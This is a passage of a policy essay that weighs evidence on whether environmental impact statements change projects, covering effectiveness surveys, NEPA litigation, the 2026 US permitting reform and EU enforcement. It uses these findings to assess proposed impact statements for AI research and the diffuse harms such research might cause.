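| Nelson 1994, UK | 30 decisions | Much assistance 23%, some 60%, little or none 17% | Not assessed |
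| Dutch ministries 1994 | 10 assessments | Effective 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on the measure | Some influence 50%, none 40% |
| Jones and Wood 1995, UK | 10 public inquiries | More than moderate weight 60%, some or moderate 40% | Modified before or during the inquiry: 0% (inspectors), 10% (developers) |
| Netherlands Commission for EIA 1996, international | 14 jurisdictions | Eight rejected 1–20% of projects, six rejected none | In six, over 80% of projects won approval with minor changes or none |
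| Sadler 1996, international | 324 questionnaires | Very influential 23%, moderately 46% | Redesign: very influential 14%, moderately 42% |
| Wood et al. 1996, UK, Germany and Spain | 18 reports | Not assessed | Modified 95%; changes mostly major in the UK, moderate in Germany, minor in Spain |
| UK Department of the Environment 1996 | 15 planning officers, 22 consultees | Officers: much 20%, some 60%; consultees: much 5%, some 32% | Not assessed |
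| ten Heuvelhof and Nauta 1997, Netherlands | 100 projects, over 600 telephone responses | Affected opinions 68% | Affected design 52% |
| Wood and Jones 1997, UK | 40 decisions | Substantial or considerable 35%, some or moderate 26%, marginal 29%, none 5% | Modified 68%, not modified 32% |
| Gwilliam 2002, England and Wales | 58 planning officers | Large 28%, medium 46%, small 24%, none 2% | Not assessed |

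The twelve studies are less independent than they look. Lee and colleagues reused Kobus and Lee's cases, Jones and Wood's ten inquiries are a subset of Wood and Jones's forty decisions, and seven of the twelve are British. The results also depend heavily on the method. The Dutch ministries examined the same ten assessments in three ways. The assessment had visibly affected the decision in 20% of cases according to the project documents, in 40% when researchers also reconstructed the history of the case, and in 60% according to the people involved. The participants may have known about influence that nobody wrote down, or they may have overstated the influence because it reflected well on them. Wood and Jones similarly found that where planning officers credited the assessment with more than a marginal influence, the officers' own summary reports did not reflect it.

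Wood and Jones's study, in which 32% of projects stayed unmodified, is the most useful of the twelve because they also asked planning officers whether the consent decision would have been different without the assessment. Officers thought the decision would have gone the other way in only one case. In 47% of cases, they thought the assessment had made no difference at all to the decision. In the remaining half, the decision would have been the same, but the assessment had brought other benefits, such as information officers could use to attach conditions to the consent.

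That strongly supports the critics on one point, that assessments hardly ever stop a project. Yet 68% of the same forty projects changed at some stage, and 31% changed only before the developer published the report, when no official had yet seen it. An assessment can change what gets built without changing whether the project is approved. That might satisfy someone who wanted culverts under the road, though someone who wanted to save the marsh would call it a failure.

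The size of the alterations is less certain. Cashmore and colleagues described most of them as fine tuning, with little effect on fundamental matters such as location. Sadler's respondents also thought that EIA usually leaves the biggest issues unaffected. Only 18% said that it always or often avoids irreversible changes, although 54% said that it always or often prevents damage that would otherwise have occurred. By contrast, Wood and colleagues found that three-quarters of the British changes were of major significance, but this finding rests on six reports, and different researchers judged the changes in each country.

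None of these studies can count the projects that developers never proposed because they knew an assessment would be required. Cashmore and colleagues cited evidence that a working EIA system deters some of the worst proposals. They also suspected that its slower effects on what agencies know, what they value and whom they answer to could matter more than its effect on any single decision. A critic can fairly reply that these benefits are the hardest to check.

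### What practitioners report

*25 years of the UK EIA System* (Jha-Thakur and Fischer, 2016) draws on a 2011 survey of 181 people who work with EIA in Britain, mostly consultants, officials and planners. When asked about EIA's main effect on decisions, 42% said it led to limited changes in projects and 13% said it led to extensive changes. More than a quarter said it made people consider the environment explicitly, which need not change anything. Just over 4% said the developer adopted the most environmentally friendly option, and about 2% saw no effect. Roughly four in ten thought the prospect of an assessment always or often influenced a project's early stages. Participants in a related workshop complained that British reports had become too long and suffered from "technical obesity".

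*Environmental assessment in The Netherlands*, based on 443 survey responses and 20 interviews, comes closest to describing assessment as paperwork in the ordinary sense. The prevailing attitude was that people carry out assessments because the law requires it, and decision-makers seldom did more than the law required. Assessments contributed little to finding new alternatives. Even so, most respondents thought assessments raised environmental awareness and helped protect the environment, so assessments done only because they are required can apparently still do some good.

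The results vary little between countries. Arts and colleagues (2012), in *The Effectiveness of EIA as an Instrument for Environmental Governance*, combined the British survey with a Dutch one and found EIA about equally effective in both countries, although they are governed differently. Runhaar, Gommers and colleagues (2019), in *The effectiveness of environmental assessment in Flanders*, reported that project assessments in Flanders had an effect comparable to those in the Netherlands, Britain and Denmark. Respondents in all four places said assessments work mainly because the law requires them. In Namibia, Nakwaya-Jacobus, Hipondoka and colleagues surveyed 110 people for *Substantive, Normative and Transactive Effectiveness of EIA*. The system was rated moderately effective at getting decision-makers to consider the findings before they decide by 44% of respondents, and marginally effective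 by 23%. Either the details of an EIA system matter less than its designers think, or questionnaires are too imprecise to detect the differences.

The second explanation is at least partly right. "Moderate influence" can mean a new route to one person and a row of trees to another. Many of the respondents also earn their living from assessments, so they probably err on the generous side. More than half of Sadler's 324 questionnaires came from members of the International Association for Impact Assessment, and the Flemish government's environment department commissioned and paid for the Flemish evaluation.

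Even people inside the profession mostly report limited changes, so the true average effect is unlikely to be large. But hardly anyone in these surveys reported no influence, which contradicts the claim that statements change nothing. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that statements usually change details and rarely change the choice itself.

### Whether they are worth the cost

In the United States, the largest burden is probably delay. CEQ examined 1,161 statements that agencies finished between January 2010 and June 2018, and found that they took an average of 4.5 years from the notice of intent to the record of decision. The median was lower, at 3.6 years, because some very slow cases raised the average. On average, the draft took 2.6 years and the final statement another 1.5, for a total of 4.1 years. DeWitt and DeWitt (2008) found an average of 3.4 years to the final statement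 for more than 2,000 statements from 1998 to 2006, so the process up to that point had become about eight months slower.

The 2023 amendments gave agencies two years to finish a full statement, though an agency can extend the deadline. Early results will tend to make the reform look more effective than it is, because the statements that agencies have both started and finished since 2023 are necessarily the quicker ones.

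The document itself is expensive, but the delay can cost much more. The Department of Energy paid contractors $220 million for 38 statements between 2003 and 2012. That is $5.8 million each on average, about four times the median, because a few were enormous. Now suppose that the bypass costs $100 million and that construction costs rise 2% a year faster than other prices. Waiting four years adds about $8 million to the bill, and for those four years drivers go without the road. (An AI conference that asks for a few paragraphs by an existing deadline imposes no comparable delay, so this part of the critics' case carries over poorly.)

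The statement doesn't account for all four years, because the clock also runs while an agency waits for money, another permit or an election. Scott Hudson, a lawyer, argues that people wrongly blame NEPA for delays in large projects and that this hides the real reasons. CEQ's data partly support him. Statements for projects with private backers took less time under the same law, 3.7 years on average, and most of the difference arose while the agency was preparing the draft and final statements. Investors who lose money every month may push harder. Projects that crossed state lines took no longer than others, though they should be more complicated. Projects in states with strict environmental laws took longer, even though those laws do not govern the federal review, so local opposition and outside pressure seem to explain part of the time. But Hudson's conclusion may go too far, since Karkkainen's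 mechanism implies that opposition causes delay partly by making agencies write more.

Few researchers have weighed the benefits of impact assessment against the money and time it takes. Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta did so in the Netherlands, asking participants whether the value that the assessment added to the decision made up for both. The net benefit was large for 14% of projects, reasonable for 26%, small for 30% and absent for the other 30%. Only 21% of the projects had shown no direct effect, so in at least roughly one project in ten, the assessment changed something but was not worth the money and time. These are the judgments of participants in one small country, before 1997, about reviews that may have been much quicker than American ones.

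Nobody has a comparable figure for the United States. *Effectiveness in NEPA decision making* (2019), a review from the University of Arizona, found that after fifty years and many thousands of reviews, researchers still had a limited understanding of what NEPA had achieved. It attributed this partly to researchers seldom using theories that could predict when a review will work and why. Case studies can show that one dam changed and another did not, but they give little idea of what to expect from the next one. Critics can point to a large and visible cost, and they may be right that it exceeds the benefit for many full statements, but they have not shown this because neither they nor the defenders have measured the benefit.

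## The view that statements work only when outsiders can enforce them

A third reading of the record is that impact statements work because an agency faces consequences if it does the study badly. On this reading, the highway officials survey the marsh carefully because someone who lives beside it may sue, and a judge may halt construction if the survey is poor. If no judge could do that, the statement would be mere paperwork, as the critics say.

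The best argument for this view comes from comparing two parts of NEPA, the duty to write impact statements and the Act's environmental policy. Courts enforced the duty but mostly left the policy alone, and Andrews found that agencies put their effort into the statements. Both parts applied to the same agencies in the same years, and a large difference between them was that outsiders could sue over the statements. It was not the only difference, since writing a statement is a definite task and the policy was vague.

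Someone who holds this view can accept most of what Gerrard says about the benefits of preparing a statement. The full study that designers try to avoid is slow partly because lawyers search it for mistakes. Dam-builders are more likely to listen to a fisheries biologist who can tell them that a court would reject their plan. Agencies answer comments because a judge may check that they did. If so, the other mechanisms depend on the threat of a lawsuit.

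### How the duty became enforceable

NEPA did not originally say who could sue. The Congressional Research Service explains that most challengers have relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law under which a court can set aside an agency's final decision if it was arbitrary or unlawful. In 1970 nobody knew how much a court would demand of an agency that had produced some kind of statement.

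In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), local opponents of a nuclear plant being built on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland challenged the commission's new rules for environmental review. The rules required an environmental statement to accompany each license application, but the hearing board did not have to consider it unless someone raised an environmental issue. Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge J. Skelly Wright saw no purpose in giving the board a statement it was free to ignore. The court held that agencies must weigh environmental costs themselves at every important stage, and that judges must reverse decisions made without doing so, although they could rarely overturn the balance an agency reached.

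The commission rewrote its rules instead of appealing, and it issued hardly any new reactor licences for well over a year while it caught up. The Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975. The commission was also the only agency that Janis credited with criteria for judging how significant a harm was. This is consistent with the idea that losing in court makes an agency take the duty seriously, though it is a single case.

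*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) limited what courts could require of agencies under NEPA. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort at Sandy Butte in Washington State, near the migration route of a large herd of mule deer. An appeals court ruled that the agency needed a complete plan for reducing the harm before it could issue the permit. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the agency had to discuss ways of reducing the harm but did not have to adopt any of them. The justices added that the Forest Service could lawfully have decided that the skiing was worth the loss of the entire herd, provided that it had followed the procedure. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court's statement that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action."

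So a judge could stop the bypass because the study of the marsh was inadequate, but not because the road would destroy the marsh. Opponents who care about the marsh therefore have to challenge the study.

### How often people sue

Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, used CEQ's published data on 1,499 federal court opinions in NEPA cases from 2001 to 2013. They estimated that challengers took about one in 450 NEPA decisions to court, and that the rate fell over the period. They concluded that critics may have overstated the burden of litigation.

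That ratio depends on an estimate of the total number of reviews. Ruple and Race took the 513 full statements, drafts included, that agencies published in an average year, assumed that these were 1% of all reviews, and arrived at about 51,300. With CEQ's later figure of 100,000 exclusions a year, the ratio would be closer to one in 900. Either way, nearly all of the reviews are exclusions for things like resurfacing a road, and almost nobody sues over those.

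Lawsuits are much more common against large projects. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects*, followed 355 projects that completed a full statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28% of them, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects and 38% of the wind projects. A 2025 study by Resources for the Future, an economics research institute, found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects with full statements were challenged, according to Joule Post. The studies differ on whether solar or wind projects are sued more often, probably because neither study had many projects of each kind. In both, lawsuits were common enough that a developer of a large energy project has to plan for one.

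Agencies usually win NEPA cases. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, reviewed 387 that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) reports that agencies won about 80% of them, and 71% of those about energy projects. *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2018) compares types of challengers in cases from the Bush and Obama years. Ruple and Race cite its results, in which environmental plaintiffs won 35% of NEPA cases in the district courts and 27% on appeal, while other plaintiffs won 16% and 14%.

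| Study | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | 1,499 opinions, 2001–2013 | About one decision in 450 challenged |
| Adelman and Glicksman | NEPA cases under Bush and Obama | Environmental plaintiffs won 35% in district courts, 27% on appeal |
| Bennon and Wilson | 355 large projects with full statements, 2010–2018 | 28% challenged |
| Breakthrough Institute | 387 appellate cases, 2013–2022 | Agencies won about 80% |

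These win rates are weak evidence of the average statement's quality. Ruple and Race point out that environmental groups have small legal budgets and choose cases they think they can win. Agencies can settle or withdraw when their case is hopeless. If both sides predicted the courts perfectly, courts would decide only close cases, however good or bad the agencies' other reviews were.

### Why rare lawsuits can shape many reviews

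Even rare lawsuits can affect how an agency prepares reviews that are never challenged. The agency cannot know at the start which reviews will end up in court, so it prepares all the controversial ones as if they might.

A rough calculation for the bypass shows the size of the incentive. Suppose the chance of a challenge is Bennon and Wilson's 28%, and an environmental group's chance of winning is the 35% that Adelman and Glicksman found. The county then has about a one in ten chance of losing. If a loss delays the road by two years, and each year adds $2 million to the price of a $100 million road, the expected loss is about $400,000. That is more than a quarter of the $1.4 million that the Department of Energy typically paid for an entire statement, so the county has reason to spend a good deal on a statement that no judge will fault. The figure is probably too high for a road, because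 Adelman and Glicksman found that the Federal Highway Administration faced only 30% of the lawsuits expected from its share of full statements. But the officials would also have to explain a loss to their superiors, which may worry them more than the money.

A ruling also affects projects that were never in court. After *Calvert Cliffs*, lawyers at every agency could read what the court required. An agency that loses a case because it ignored a reasonable alternative to one dam will consider more alternatives to the next one.

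Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent less time on their statements were sued more often. This fits the idea that careful work protects an agency from lawsuits, but highway and aviation agencies take longer than most and may be sued less for other reasons. Nobody seems to have checked whether agencies that are rarely sued change their projects less, which would be a more direct test.

The litigation figures fit all three views. Ruple and Race infer from the rarity of lawsuits that they are not much of a burden. The Breakthrough Institute infers from how often agencies win that most lawsuits only cause delay. Someone who thinks enforcement is essential would predict that lawsuits are rare and that agencies usually win, because agencies that fear the courts write statements that hold up in court.

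### The same threat causes delay

An agency worries about a lawsuit only if it can do the agency some harm, and that harm is mostly delay. The Breakthrough Institute estimated that lawsuits delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average, but it counted from the approval to the end of the appeal. Developers can often build during some of that time, so 3.9 years is closer to an upper limit. In the Resources for the Future study, challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for unchallenged ones. The 15-month difference is a more believable measure of delay, although opponents choose controversial projects, which would probably have been slower anyway.

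Opponents of a road may not care whether the hydrology chapter of its impact statement is accurate, but they can use a mistake in it to delay the road, and a long enough delay may persuade the county to give up. Agencies respond by adding pages, for the reasons Karkkainen described.

The threat of a lawsuit also changes projects. An agency that expects a bird society to sue can negotiate with it beforehand and move the road, which is cheaper than two years in court. But the agency makes that concession to whoever is most able to sue, so a marsh with a well-funded bird society nearby will be better protected from the road than an equally valuable marsh without one.

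### American law since 2025

Until 2025, challengers could measure an agency's review against CEQ's detailed regulations. CEQ then withdrew the regulations, leaving challengers fewer definite requirements to cite, although the Congressional Research Service noted that courts were already questioning CEQ's authority to issue binding rules. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, also in 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what a review covers.

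The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act went much further. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, 2026, and the House accepted the Senate's text by 249 to 176 on December 1. President Donald Trump signed it on December 3, and its changes to NEPA took effect immediately. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) called it the biggest overhaul of the federal process in decades. Joule Post sets out the main changes to NEPA.

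- Challengers have 150 days to sue. They used to have up to six years.
- They must have raised the issue themselves during the public comment period, and they must allege direct harm. The comment requirement applies only to projects whose comment period comes after the signing.
- A court that finds a review inadequate can only send it back for correction, while the approval stays in force. Lawyers call this remand without vacatur, vacatur being the cancellation of the approval.
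- A court can no longer halt work with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before the case is decided, on the strength of a possible NEPA violation alone.

Suppose the highway officials never looked for nesting birds in the marsh. A resident who pointed this out in her comments sues within 150 days and wins two years later. Under the old law, the judge would normally have cancelled the approval. Now the county can keep building while the officials do the survey, and the road may open before they finish.

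The Act's limit on remedies seems much more important than its filing deadline, which Joule Post calls the sharpest change. Even Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who attacked the bill in a memo before it passed, thought 150 days was more than enough for anyone who had followed the review. A case now begins with a one-page petition to an appeals court instead of a full complaint to a district court, which may also make lawsuits quicker because there is one less court to go through.

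Bookbinder was more worried about who can sue. Under the old law, a plaintiff could rely on a point that anyone had raised in the comments, so an objection from one group's hydrologist could support every group's lawsuit. By his account, each plaintiff can now argue only the points it raised itself, and nobody yet knows what "direct harm" means. The old rule was less generous in practice, because judges had some discretion to dismiss objections that a plaintiff had not raised in its own comments. The new rule gives groups a reason to submit every objection they can think of, which is likely to make the comments harder to read.

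Federal money alone no longer brings every project under NEPA. The Act applies to "major federal actions", and the bill lengthened the list of things that do not count as one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). Under the Senate's late changes, projects that the Department of Transportation funds stay covered unless the federal share is below $10 million, as ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* explains. The county's bypass would still need a review, because federal money pays for most of it. A smaller road with $8 million of federal money would not need a review because of that funding, but it might if it required a federal permit to fill the wetland.

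Congress also wrote the principle of *Robertson* into the statute, using a clause from the U.S. Senate's *Substitute Amendment to Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*.

### Whether the duty is still enforceable

Critics think the Act leaves no effective way to enforce NEPA. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, opposed the bill. Its lawyer Sankar (2026) argued in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that without meaningful remedies NEPA would be virtually impossible to enforce, above all against officials acting in bad faith. Bookbinder predicted that agencies would put minimal effort into their reviews, because the worst a court could do was give them more work. He also thought that a separate part of the bill, which restricts the government's power to change a permit after issuing it, would prevent an agency from acting on what it learned from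 the corrected study. If he is right about that, officials could not change the road's permits after counting the birds.

Supporters of the bill read it differently. C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a climate policy organisation, had backed the bill since its introduction and paid the law firm Arnold & Porter to analyse objections from seventeen state attorneys general. The firm pointed out that, with some exceptions, the bill did not significantly change what courts can do under the other laws that govern permits. An agency that grants a permit to fill the marsh must still defend it under the Clean Water Act, and will normally use the NEPA study to do that. The firm concluded that NEPA would probably remain a meaningful part of that defence. It also noted that the restriction on changing permits exempts court orders and actions taken under any applicable law or regulation, which may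 answer Bookbinder's point about the corrected study.

Both sides have a stake, and courts have not yet interpreted the Act. The supporters' argument is good for projects that need another federal permit with a real standard, but weak for harms that only NEPA covers, which are the ones where the impact statement matters most.

Bookbinder also concedes in his memo that judges had already become much more reluctant to cancel permits over a faulty study, because they knew the agency would probably reach the same decision again. This weakens the critics' case. The Congressional Research Service still described cancellation as the ordinary remedy in 2025, at least when an agency had skipped the review or made a mistake that cast serious doubt on its decision. The Act therefore removed a power that judges still had, though some were using it less.

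Agencies still have to fear one kind of lawsuit, over missed deadlines for studies. Project sponsors have been able to bring these suits since 2023, and the 2026 bill added penalties. In the version Bookbinder analysed, senior staff responsible for a late review would have to spend at least half their working week fixing it, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until it was done. Agencies now face consequences for late studies that they do not face for thin ones, so if officials respond to enforcement, their studies should become faster and thinner.

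### Enforcement in Europe

The European Union has kept the remedy that the United States gave up. Environmental groups automatically have a sufficient interest to challenge a project's approval in a national court, and the procedure must not be prohibitively expensive. These rights date from a 2003 amendment that implemented the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions. In *Wells* (2004), a case about a British quarry, the European Court of Justice ruled that authorities must remedy a failure to assess a project, for instance by suspending or revoking its approval.

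In 2015 the same court ruled against Germany for limiting challengers to the objections they had raised during the consultation, a rule close to the one the United States adopted eleven years later. European judges can still let a faulty consent stand if they are satisfied that the decision would have been the same without the mistake, but the court held in *Altrip* (2013) that they may not make the challenger prove otherwise. The exception for such consents could be large, since the British planning officers in Wood and Jones's study hardly ever thought that an assessment had reversed a decision.

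Individuals can enforce the directive, and so can the European Commission, which can take a government to court for failing to apply it, as it did with the Dutch thresholds. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a regulation to speed up environmental assessments, with a single point of contact for developers. The public's right to go to court rests partly on the Aarhus Convention, which the EU cannot amend on its own.

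The European evidence counts somewhat against the strict version of this view. Barker and Wood found that assessments changed projects in the early and mid-1990s, before the directive gave anyone a right to sue and when environmental groups in some countries had little access to the courts. But the developers in their study needed consent from an authority that had read the report. A regulator who can refuse consent may have the same effect as a judge. If so, statements depend on someone other than the author being able to withhold something the author wants.

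### How the 2026 Act could test this view

American agencies used to face both a duty to write impact statements and the threat of lawsuits over them, so researchers could not separate the two effects. Agencies must still write the statements, but courts can no longer stop a project because of them. If projects keep changing during review as much as before, enforcement mattered less than its defenders claimed.

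Comparing two groups of projects would test this view better than comparing projects before and after December 2026, because too much else changed at about the same time. CEQ's regulations were rescinded, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies, and agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures under the new Act. As Arnold & Porter pointed out, some projects need another federal permit that a court can still cancel, while others were exposed to a lawsuit only under NEPA. The threat of a lawsuit has fallen much more for the second group. If projects in that group start to change less during review while those in the first group change as much as before, that would be strong evidence that enforcement matters. If both groups change less, the cause may be the tighter deadlines or the lighter rules. The comparison is imperfect because the Act also amended the Clean Water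 Act and the Endangered Species Act.

Researchers would need to record each project's physical effects, such as the acres disturbed or the tons of soot emitted, as described in the sponsor's first proposal, the draft statement, the final statement and the approval. Ruple and Capone's studies of drilling provide a baseline. Someone would also have to visit the sites afterwards, because an agency that no longer fears a court challenge may keep promising culverts but stop installing them, and the documents alone would not show this.

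The results will take years, because a full statement that an agency starts in 2027 may not be finished until 2029. Statements that were in draft when the president signed the Act could give an earlier indication, because agencies drafted them under the old threat and will finish them under the new rules. But they would show only the changes made after the draft, and Gerrard thinks most of the benefit comes earlier.

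Habit could also keep reviews good for a while after enforcement weakens. The engineers, biologists and consultants who write statements learned their work when courts could stop a project, and they will not forget it in a year or two. Good reviews in 2036 would therefore be much stronger evidence against the enforcement view than good reviews in 2028, which would prove little.

The data may be hard to get. CEQ's published survey of NEPA lawsuits covers only 2001 to 2013, and in 2020 Ruple and Race found no government-wide system tracking them. If agencies stop publishing drafts now that CEQ's rules are gone, researchers will lose the earlier version that nearly every study has relied on.

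### Who could enforce a statement about AI research

If this view is right, whether an AI impact statement works depends mainly on who can withhold something from a researcher who writes a bad one. Five parties might be able to do this.

- Peer reviewers can ask for a better statement or refer the paper for ethics review. They see the work in detail, but they only advise, and they are researchers in the same field who will soon submit papers of their own.
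- Programme chairs, who run a conference's selection of papers, can refuse to publish. This is the nearest thing a conference has to vacatur. If they accept the paper and merely ask the authors to improve the statement, they are doing what American courts do now. Even a refusal does not stop the authors from posting the paper online.
- Funders can hold back money before the work starts, when a project is easiest to change. They have no hold over researchers who don't need their grants.
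- Employers can stop a project or keep its results private at any stage. They are also the least independent, since a company that wants the research is in the position of a highway agency reviewing its own road.
- Courts could act if a statute or contract created a duty, for example if a grant agreement required an honest statement. The rules of a conference give an outsider no obvious right to sue, and someone harmed years later by a system built on the research would have trouble showing that the missing paragraph caused it.

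Only courts would let outsiders start the process, as the resident by the marsh could. Everywhere else on the list, a person who expects to be harmed depends on an insider to raise the objection. A conference or funder could change this by publishing statements before it decides and answering the objections it receives, but it would still decide whether its own answers were adequate.

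## The view that the comparison fails because AI research harms are diffuse

Someone could accept all the evidence about environmental review and still doubt that it predicts anything about AI. Nearly all of that evidence comes from roads, wells, power plants and land plans. A research paper differs from these because many of the harms people fear from AI research, such as fraud and surveillance, would happen far away, years later, and through the decisions of people the authors never meet.

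The argument runs as follows.

1. Environmental review deals with a bounded project, which has a site, a baseline (the condition of the site before anyone builds) and neighbours.
2. Review changes projects because of those features. A biologist can walk through the marsh, officials can compare the road with no road, and residents who would lose the marsh will read the draft and complain.
3. Most AI research has no site, baseline or neighbours.
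4. The environmental record is therefore a poor guide to what statements will do for AI research.

The first premise fits the projects that researchers have studied, although NEPA also covers national regulations, which have no site. The third is true of a paper on faster ways to train models but not of a collection of photographs of students. The second is most worth testing, because if environmental review can deal with harms that have no site and no neighbours, review of AI research may not need a site or neighbours either.

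### Six properties of a diffuse harm

Suppose a university group publishes a cheaper way to copy a person's voice from a few seconds of audio. Two years later, a man in another country uses an app built on the method to call a retired woman in her grandson's voice and ask for bail money. The harm is diffuse in several ways.

- It has no location. The next call could go to anyone with a telephone.
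- It has many contributors, including earlier papers on speech, the company that made the app and the website where the caller found the grandson's voice.
- It happens only because other people make choices, above all the caller.
- It comes late, long after anyone could have changed the research.
- It has no agreed unit. Nobody can say how much fraud the paper added.
- No group had a reason to object beforehand. The woman did not know that she would be a victim and had never heard of the paper.

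These properties often occur together, but climate change helps to separate them. Greenhouse gases come from billions of sources and do damage everywhere over many decades, and much of the carbon dioxide comes from fuel that one company extracts and others burn. But the gases can be measured in tonnes. Environmental review has dealt with climate change for long enough to show which of the six properties it can handle.

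### A rule about trucks

In 2006 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued new fuel economy standards for light trucks, such as pickups and SUVs. It wrote an environmental assessment that estimated the carbon dioxide the trucks would emit. Together with an earlier rule, the new standards would cut the trucks' lifetime emissions by 122 to 196 million tonnes. The agency decided that this change was too small to need a full impact statement, and several states and environmental groups sued.

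In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against NHTSA. The agency had argued that a 0.2% fall in carbon dioxide emissions was obviously insignificant. The states replied that the climate might change abruptly beyond some threshold, so nobody could know without an analysis whether 0.2% or 10% would matter. The judges agreed that the question needed a proper answer. They said that one fuel economy rule might have an "individually minor" effect, but several together could be significant. The agency therefore had to consider its rule alongside other sources of emissions, including those it did not control.

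The judges also found that a total in tonnes was not enough, comparing it to an earlier case in which an agency had added up the acres it planned to log without describing what the logging would do to the watershed. They found NHTSA's alternatives too similar as well. For 2010 trucks, the alternatives ranged only from 22.2 to 23.6 miles per gallon, while an environmental group had proposed standards that would reach 26 by 2011.

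NHTSA also said that it was not responsible for the remaining emissions, because Congress had told it to set only standards that carmakers could practicably meet. It relied on *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004). In that case, the Supreme Court excused a truck safety agency from studying the effects of letting in Mexican trucks, because the president had decided to admit them and the agency could not keep them out. The Ninth Circuit found NHTSA's situation different because NHTSA could have set stricter standards if a study had supported them.

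By the same test, a research funder is in NHTSA's position, while a conference that receives a finished paper already posted online is closer to the truck safety agency.

So environmental review can deal with a harm that has no location and many contributors, at least in the sense that a court can demand a serious analysis of it. It is less clear whether the analysis reduces the harm. The first version of the ruling, in 2007, ordered a full statement, but Kass (2009) explains in *A NEPA Climate Paradox* that the court revised it to let the agency redo the shorter assessment instead. Fuel economy standards rose in later years, but Congress had separately required that in December 2007, so the ruling may have contributed little.

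### Adding up tonnes

Suppose a new power plant would emit 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes, so the plant's share is

1,000,000 ÷ 40,000,000,000 = 0.000025, or 0.0025%.

The developer can report this figure in an impact statement and call it negligible, but so could the developers of 40,000 such plants, which together would emit as much as the whole world does now. Any project's share looks tiny if the total is large enough, so the share is a poor guide to whether the project matters.

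Measuring emissions in tonnes helps with this problem because tonnes can be added up across projects and given a price. Four hundred such plants would produce 1% of world emissions. In the NHTSA case, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had valued the damage at $50 per ton of carbon, or about $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide. At that price, the plant does nearly $14 million of damage a year, however much everyone else emits.

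NHTSA had left carbon out of its cost-benefit analysis, arguing that published estimates of its value varied too widely. The judges held, under the fuel economy law rather than NEPA, that the value was uncertain but "certainly not zero". One option close to the rule NHTSA chose would have cut emissions by 73 million tonnes over the trucks' lifetimes compared with keeping the existing standard. The agency described the whole range of impacts as "very narrow and minimal", but at $13.60 a ton that reduction is worth about $1 billion before discounting.

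Even with a unit for measuring emissions, Kass thought it was hard to decide when one project's emissions were "significant" enough to require a full statement. Kass considered estimating them relatively straightforward, since software for it already existed. The researchers behind the voice-copying paper cannot make even that kind of estimate for the harm their work might cause.

Police and banks count fraud in dollars, so the difficulty is not the lack of a unit. With carbon, the developer only has to estimate how much gas the plant will emit. A tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, so climate scientists can work out that damage once for everybody. An impact statement for the voice paper would need a similar quantity, one that the researchers could measure in their own work and that rose in proportion to later fraud.

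Downloads, citations and training compute are all poor measures of the harm AI research may cause. Download counts include students as well as criminals, and citations come mostly from other researchers. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, and the EU's AI Act uses it to identify models that may pose systemic risks, but it only roughly tracks what a model can do and is a poor predictor of how people will use it.

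Research contributions also do not add up the way tonnes do. Two papers may each be useless to a fraudster but dangerous together, or the second may add nothing because the first already made the fraud easy. A paper may also bring the fraud forward by only a month if another group was about to publish the same method. Oil has a similar problem, since closing one well may lead another company to pump more. Economists can estimate that effect from prices and demand, but they have no comparable way to estimate it for research ideas.

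The Ninth Circuit's point about carbon, that a rough figure is better than the zero an author implies by leaving the harm out, is harder to apply to a single AI paper. The challengers in that case had produced a range of estimates that did not include zero. For any one paper on voice copying, the range probably does include zero, and it may include negative values if the paper also helps banks detect fake voices. If police recorded which software fraudsters had used, researchers could at least estimate how much fraud each program made possible, and then argue about how to divide it among the papers behind the program.

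Many environmental harms also lack a common unit. Nobody measures a lost nesting site and a spoiled view on the same scale. An impact statement for a proposed road describes both in words, and engineers can still decide to move the road. This works because a single road can do noticeable damage. The lack of a common unit is a serious obstacle only when a harm also has many contributors, because then each contribution looks negligible and nobody can add them up. Most of the feared harms of general AI research have many contributors and no common unit.

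### Harm through other people's choices

Lawyers call an effect downstream when it occurs only after other people act on what a project makes possible. In recent cases about oil, the highest courts of the United States and the United Kingdom reached very different conclusions about how far a developer or agency must study such effects.

Schaeffer's *NEPA, Reconsidered* recounts the American case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which arose from a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin in Utah to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, studied the line itself at length but did not fully analyse the extra drilling that would supply it or the refining of the oil at its destination. An appeals court found the study inadequate, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

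According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court accepted that effects in other places or at later times "may fall within NEPA", but it told judges to defer to agencies about how far to follow them. It also held that an agency need not analyse projects separate from the one in front of it, such as new wells. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, but three gave the narrower reason that the Board had no power to refuse a railway because of what others would do with its cargo.

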